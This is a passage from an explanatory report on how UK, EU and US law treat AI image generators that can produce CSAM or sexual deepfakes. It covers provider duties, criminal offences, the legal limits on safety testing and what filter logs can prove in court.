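Because of this gap, two products built on the same model can have different legal duties. On 8 December 2026, the government opened a seven-week consultation on bringing more chatbots under the illegal-content rules (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026).

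A service that the Act covers must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering the most serious kinds, including CSAM and intimate image abuse, and remove illegal content quickly once it knows about it. Ofcom sets out suitable measures in codes of practice, which it has been strengthening through *Online Safety* (2025). A provider that follows the codes counts as having met the corresponding duties, which gives it more certainty than the EU's "adequate" standard does. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

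The Act also requires providers to keep written records of their risk assessments and the measures they have taken. Ofcom could learn from these records that a company had decided to run an image classifier, and why. Ofcom would need test results or operating data to find out how often the classifier missed something, and it has separate powers to demand them.

Criminal law increasingly covers the creation of intimate images without consent. In England and Wales, it is now an offence to intentionally create or solicit an intimate image of another person without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. The offence comes from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and only magistrates' courts can try it (Bailie, 2026, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*). South Korea is much stricter, with up to seven years in prison for creating a sexual deepfake and up to three for possessing or watching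 one.

Because soliciting is also an offence, a user may still be liable when a filter blocks their prompt. If a court treated the prompt as a request for an image, the log of the blocked prompt could be used as evidence against the user.

Other offences apply to the tools. In October 2026, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on new offences covering nudification tools. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also creates an offence covering AI models made or adapted to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence includes possession, so police could act against someone who had such a model on a laptop, even if they found no images.

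These offences are aimed at tools for abuse. They apply less obviously to a general image generator with a weak filter than the EU ban does, since the ban also covers foreseeable misuse. Ministers are considering further action on degrading and abusive online behaviour, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026).

### The United States

The main federal law on sexual deepfakes, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule.

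The Act doesn't require a generator to refuse any request. X has removal duties because users publish there, but an app that delivers a picture privately to one user probably has none. The 48-hour removal deadline starts only when the victim complains, and by then other people may have saved the picture. As in the EU, the definition requires nudity or sexually explicit conduct, so it generally doesn't cover edits that put someone in a bikini.

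Federal law requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM violations to NCMEC once they know about them. A large provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation and $1 million for later ones. The statute expressly doesn't require companies to search for the material, so a company that runs no filter may have less to report than one that does.

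A provider must preserve the contents of each report it makes to NCMEC for a year, up from 90 days before Congress changed the law in 2024. This is the closest American law comes to a mandatory filter log, but it covers only what the company reported, not the images that the filter passed or the adult material it blocked. The provider also has wide discretion over what to put in a report, which may be one reason about half of NCMEC's AI-related reports from 2025 didn't show how anyone had used AI.

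| Rule | What the provider must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Automatic logs of relevant events | At least six months |
| EU AI Office order | The data and documents named in the order | As the order requires |
| UK Online Safety Act | Written risk assessments and measures taken | No period tied to individual requests |
| US reporting law | The contents of each report to NCMEC | One year |

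State laws add duties that vary widely. A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. A general image generator has other purposes, so the law would hardly affect it even if its filters were poor. California's AB 621, passed in 2025, applies to companies that keep providing essential services to a deepfake pornography site after receiving evidence of what the site does. It could affect a hosting company or payment firm that has never run an image model.

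Consumer protection law may matter more to mainstream providers. It lets a state sue over misleading statements about a product, as Virginia and Oregon have done over Grok. A company that has no legal duty to run a particular filter can still be sued for advertising one that doesn't work as described.

### How can a developer test for material it may not make?

A developer can test whether a model can draw a weapon by asking it to and looking at the result. With CSAM, a successful test would produce an illegal image, and deleting it immediately wouldn't change the fact that somebody had made it.

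American law has a narrow defence for a person who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys or reports them. This defence is of little use to a company that needs hundreds of attempts to measure a failure rate. When OpenAI described the problem in 2025, federal law had no general exception for safety testing and no scheme under which an agency could authorise a company to carry it out.

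In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. Parliament put the power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The Act doesn't authorise any particular company. Ministers have to set the conditions in regulations, and the government said it would consult experts on keeping the material secure and protecting testers' wellbeing. A developer that tests models this way without authorisation still risks prosecution.

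A British authorisation also wouldn't protect an American company from prosecution at home. The company could let an authorised British body run the tests and send back only findings such as how many attempts succeeded and which filter layer failed. It could then fix the system without receiving any of the images, although its engineers wouldn't see what had gone wrong.

The EU's CSAM ban makes an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning that the person had a lawful reason for the act. Recital 13 gives the example of red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail, when its purpose is to check compliance with the ban. But a recital can't override a country's criminal code, so a developer with offices in Dublin and Warsaw would need to check both Irish and Polish law before starting such tests.

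Most developers therefore test indirectly. They can check separately whether the model produces explicit pictures of adults and ordinary pictures of children, because a model that can produce both may be able to combine them. They can use a legal stand-in, as in the experiment with children wearing glasses. Or they can run abusive requests through the prompt filter with the generator disconnected, so that no picture can result.

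If a developer tries the last method with 1,000 prompts and the filter blocks 990, the developer still doesn't know what would have happened to the other ten. The model might have declined them all. If it had made ten illegal pictures, an image filter with 90% recall would have missed about one, and a filter with 60% recall about four. This range is realistic, because the recall of OpenAI's CSAM classifier ranged from about 60% to about 90% across racial groups. A test on adult images could easily suggest 90% recall when the filter's recall on illegal images was 60%.

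The image filter is easier to test than the generator because the test needs only existing images. An organisation that lawfully holds abuse material can run the classifier on it and return the scores, much as OpenAI did with NCMEC's help. This does not show how the filter performs on the pictures that this generator would make. Those may differ from old photographs and from the output of other models, and they may be the pictures that the filter classifies least accurately.

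The EU requires providers to have safeguards that "demonstrably" reduce the likelihood of CSAM, but in some countries the most direct way to demonstrate this would be a crime. Regulators will presumably have to accept proxy tests for now, and a provider would be wise to record why it chose each proxy and what it couldn't test.

### What would a filter log prove in court?

Suppose a woman sues the operator of an image generator over a sexual deepfake of her that is circulating. The operator produces a log entry as evidence that its image filter blocked the request. Before relying on the entry, a court has to decide whether it is what the operator says it is, and then whether it is accurate.

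In American federal courts, somebody has to authenticate the record. An engineer can testify how the logging system works and why its results are accurate. Under Rule 902(13) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified person can instead certify this in writing. Rule 902(14) allows a similar certificate for a copy whose hash matches the original. The other side can challenge either certificate. The person who signs will usually be the provider's employee, because few outsiders understand the system well enough.

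Hearsay rules restrict the use of statements made outside court. American courts generally don't treat purely automatic output, such as a timestamp, as a person's statement, but a reviewer's note that a picture "looks under 18" counts as one. The operator could try to introduce that note as a routine business record. A judge can reject it if its source or the way it was prepared suggests that it isn't trustworthy, for example if staff wrote it after the lawsuit began. The woman can more easily use the operator's log against the operator, because a party's own statements aren't hearsay when its opponent offers them.

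Whether a classifier's accuracy matters in court depends on what its score is offered to prove. The operator may offer a score of 0.84 only to show that the filter returned that number and the software then stopped, which is true whether or not the filter was right. If a prosecutor offers the same score as proof that the picture was illegal, it is being used like expert testimony, and the defence will want to know the classifier's error rate. In 2025, the US federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 that would apply the reliability standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence of this kind.

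A log of whether and when a reviewer opened a file could also affect whether prosecutors can use the file. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's hash matching had flagged four email attachments as CSAM, and Google reported them without an employee opening them. A police officer then viewed them without a warrant. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that this was an unlawful search, because the officer learned more from viewing the files than Google had from the hash match. Some other federal appeals courts have taken a different view of similar searches.

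English courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Post Office scandal badly damaged confidence in this rule, because courts had convicted hundreds of people who ran local branches, relying partly on accounting records from a faulty system called Horizon. In 2025, the government asked for evidence on reforming the presumption. A defendant who wants to dispute a filter log faces a similar difficulty to the branch operators, because the records that might reveal a fault belong to the company.

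Under the EU's rules on electronic identification, courts presume that entries in a "qualified" electronic ledger are intact and in the right order. The presumption doesn't cover whether an entry was true in the first place. A ledger qualifies only if its operator has passed an official assessment, so a provider can't get this status just by publishing a hash chain. Receipts from a scheme like Kamimura's could support an argument that a record hadn't changed, but without qualified status a court would have to weigh them like other technical evidence.

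Even a genuine log entry may prove little in the woman's case, because it would show only that the system recorded a block for one request at one time. The user might have succeeded on the next attempt, through another account or with another company's tool. Her lawyers would so ask for every request from the account and for any delivered picture with a matching hash. Failing to find a match wouldn't clear the operator, since somebody may have cropped or compressed the picture. The log also identifies only an account, so proving who was typing would take other evidence.

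A regulator assessing the whole system needs different evidence. A provider might show that it blocked a million requests last month, but that could result from a good filter, many abusive users or frequent over-blocking. The regulator would learn more from a random sample of the pictures the filter allowed. To be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 delivered pictures were forbidden, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 and find no forbidden ones.

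Such a sample works only if the provider has kept the pictures or can reproduce them, and it would expose the private images of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Recital 12 says that providers' methods for tracking misuse must comply with EU privacy law, which limits how long they can keep personal data. A provider could instead choose a small random sample before anyone knew which requests would matter, and keep it under strict access rules. If the sample might contain CSAM, only reviewers with legal authority to handle such material could check the results.
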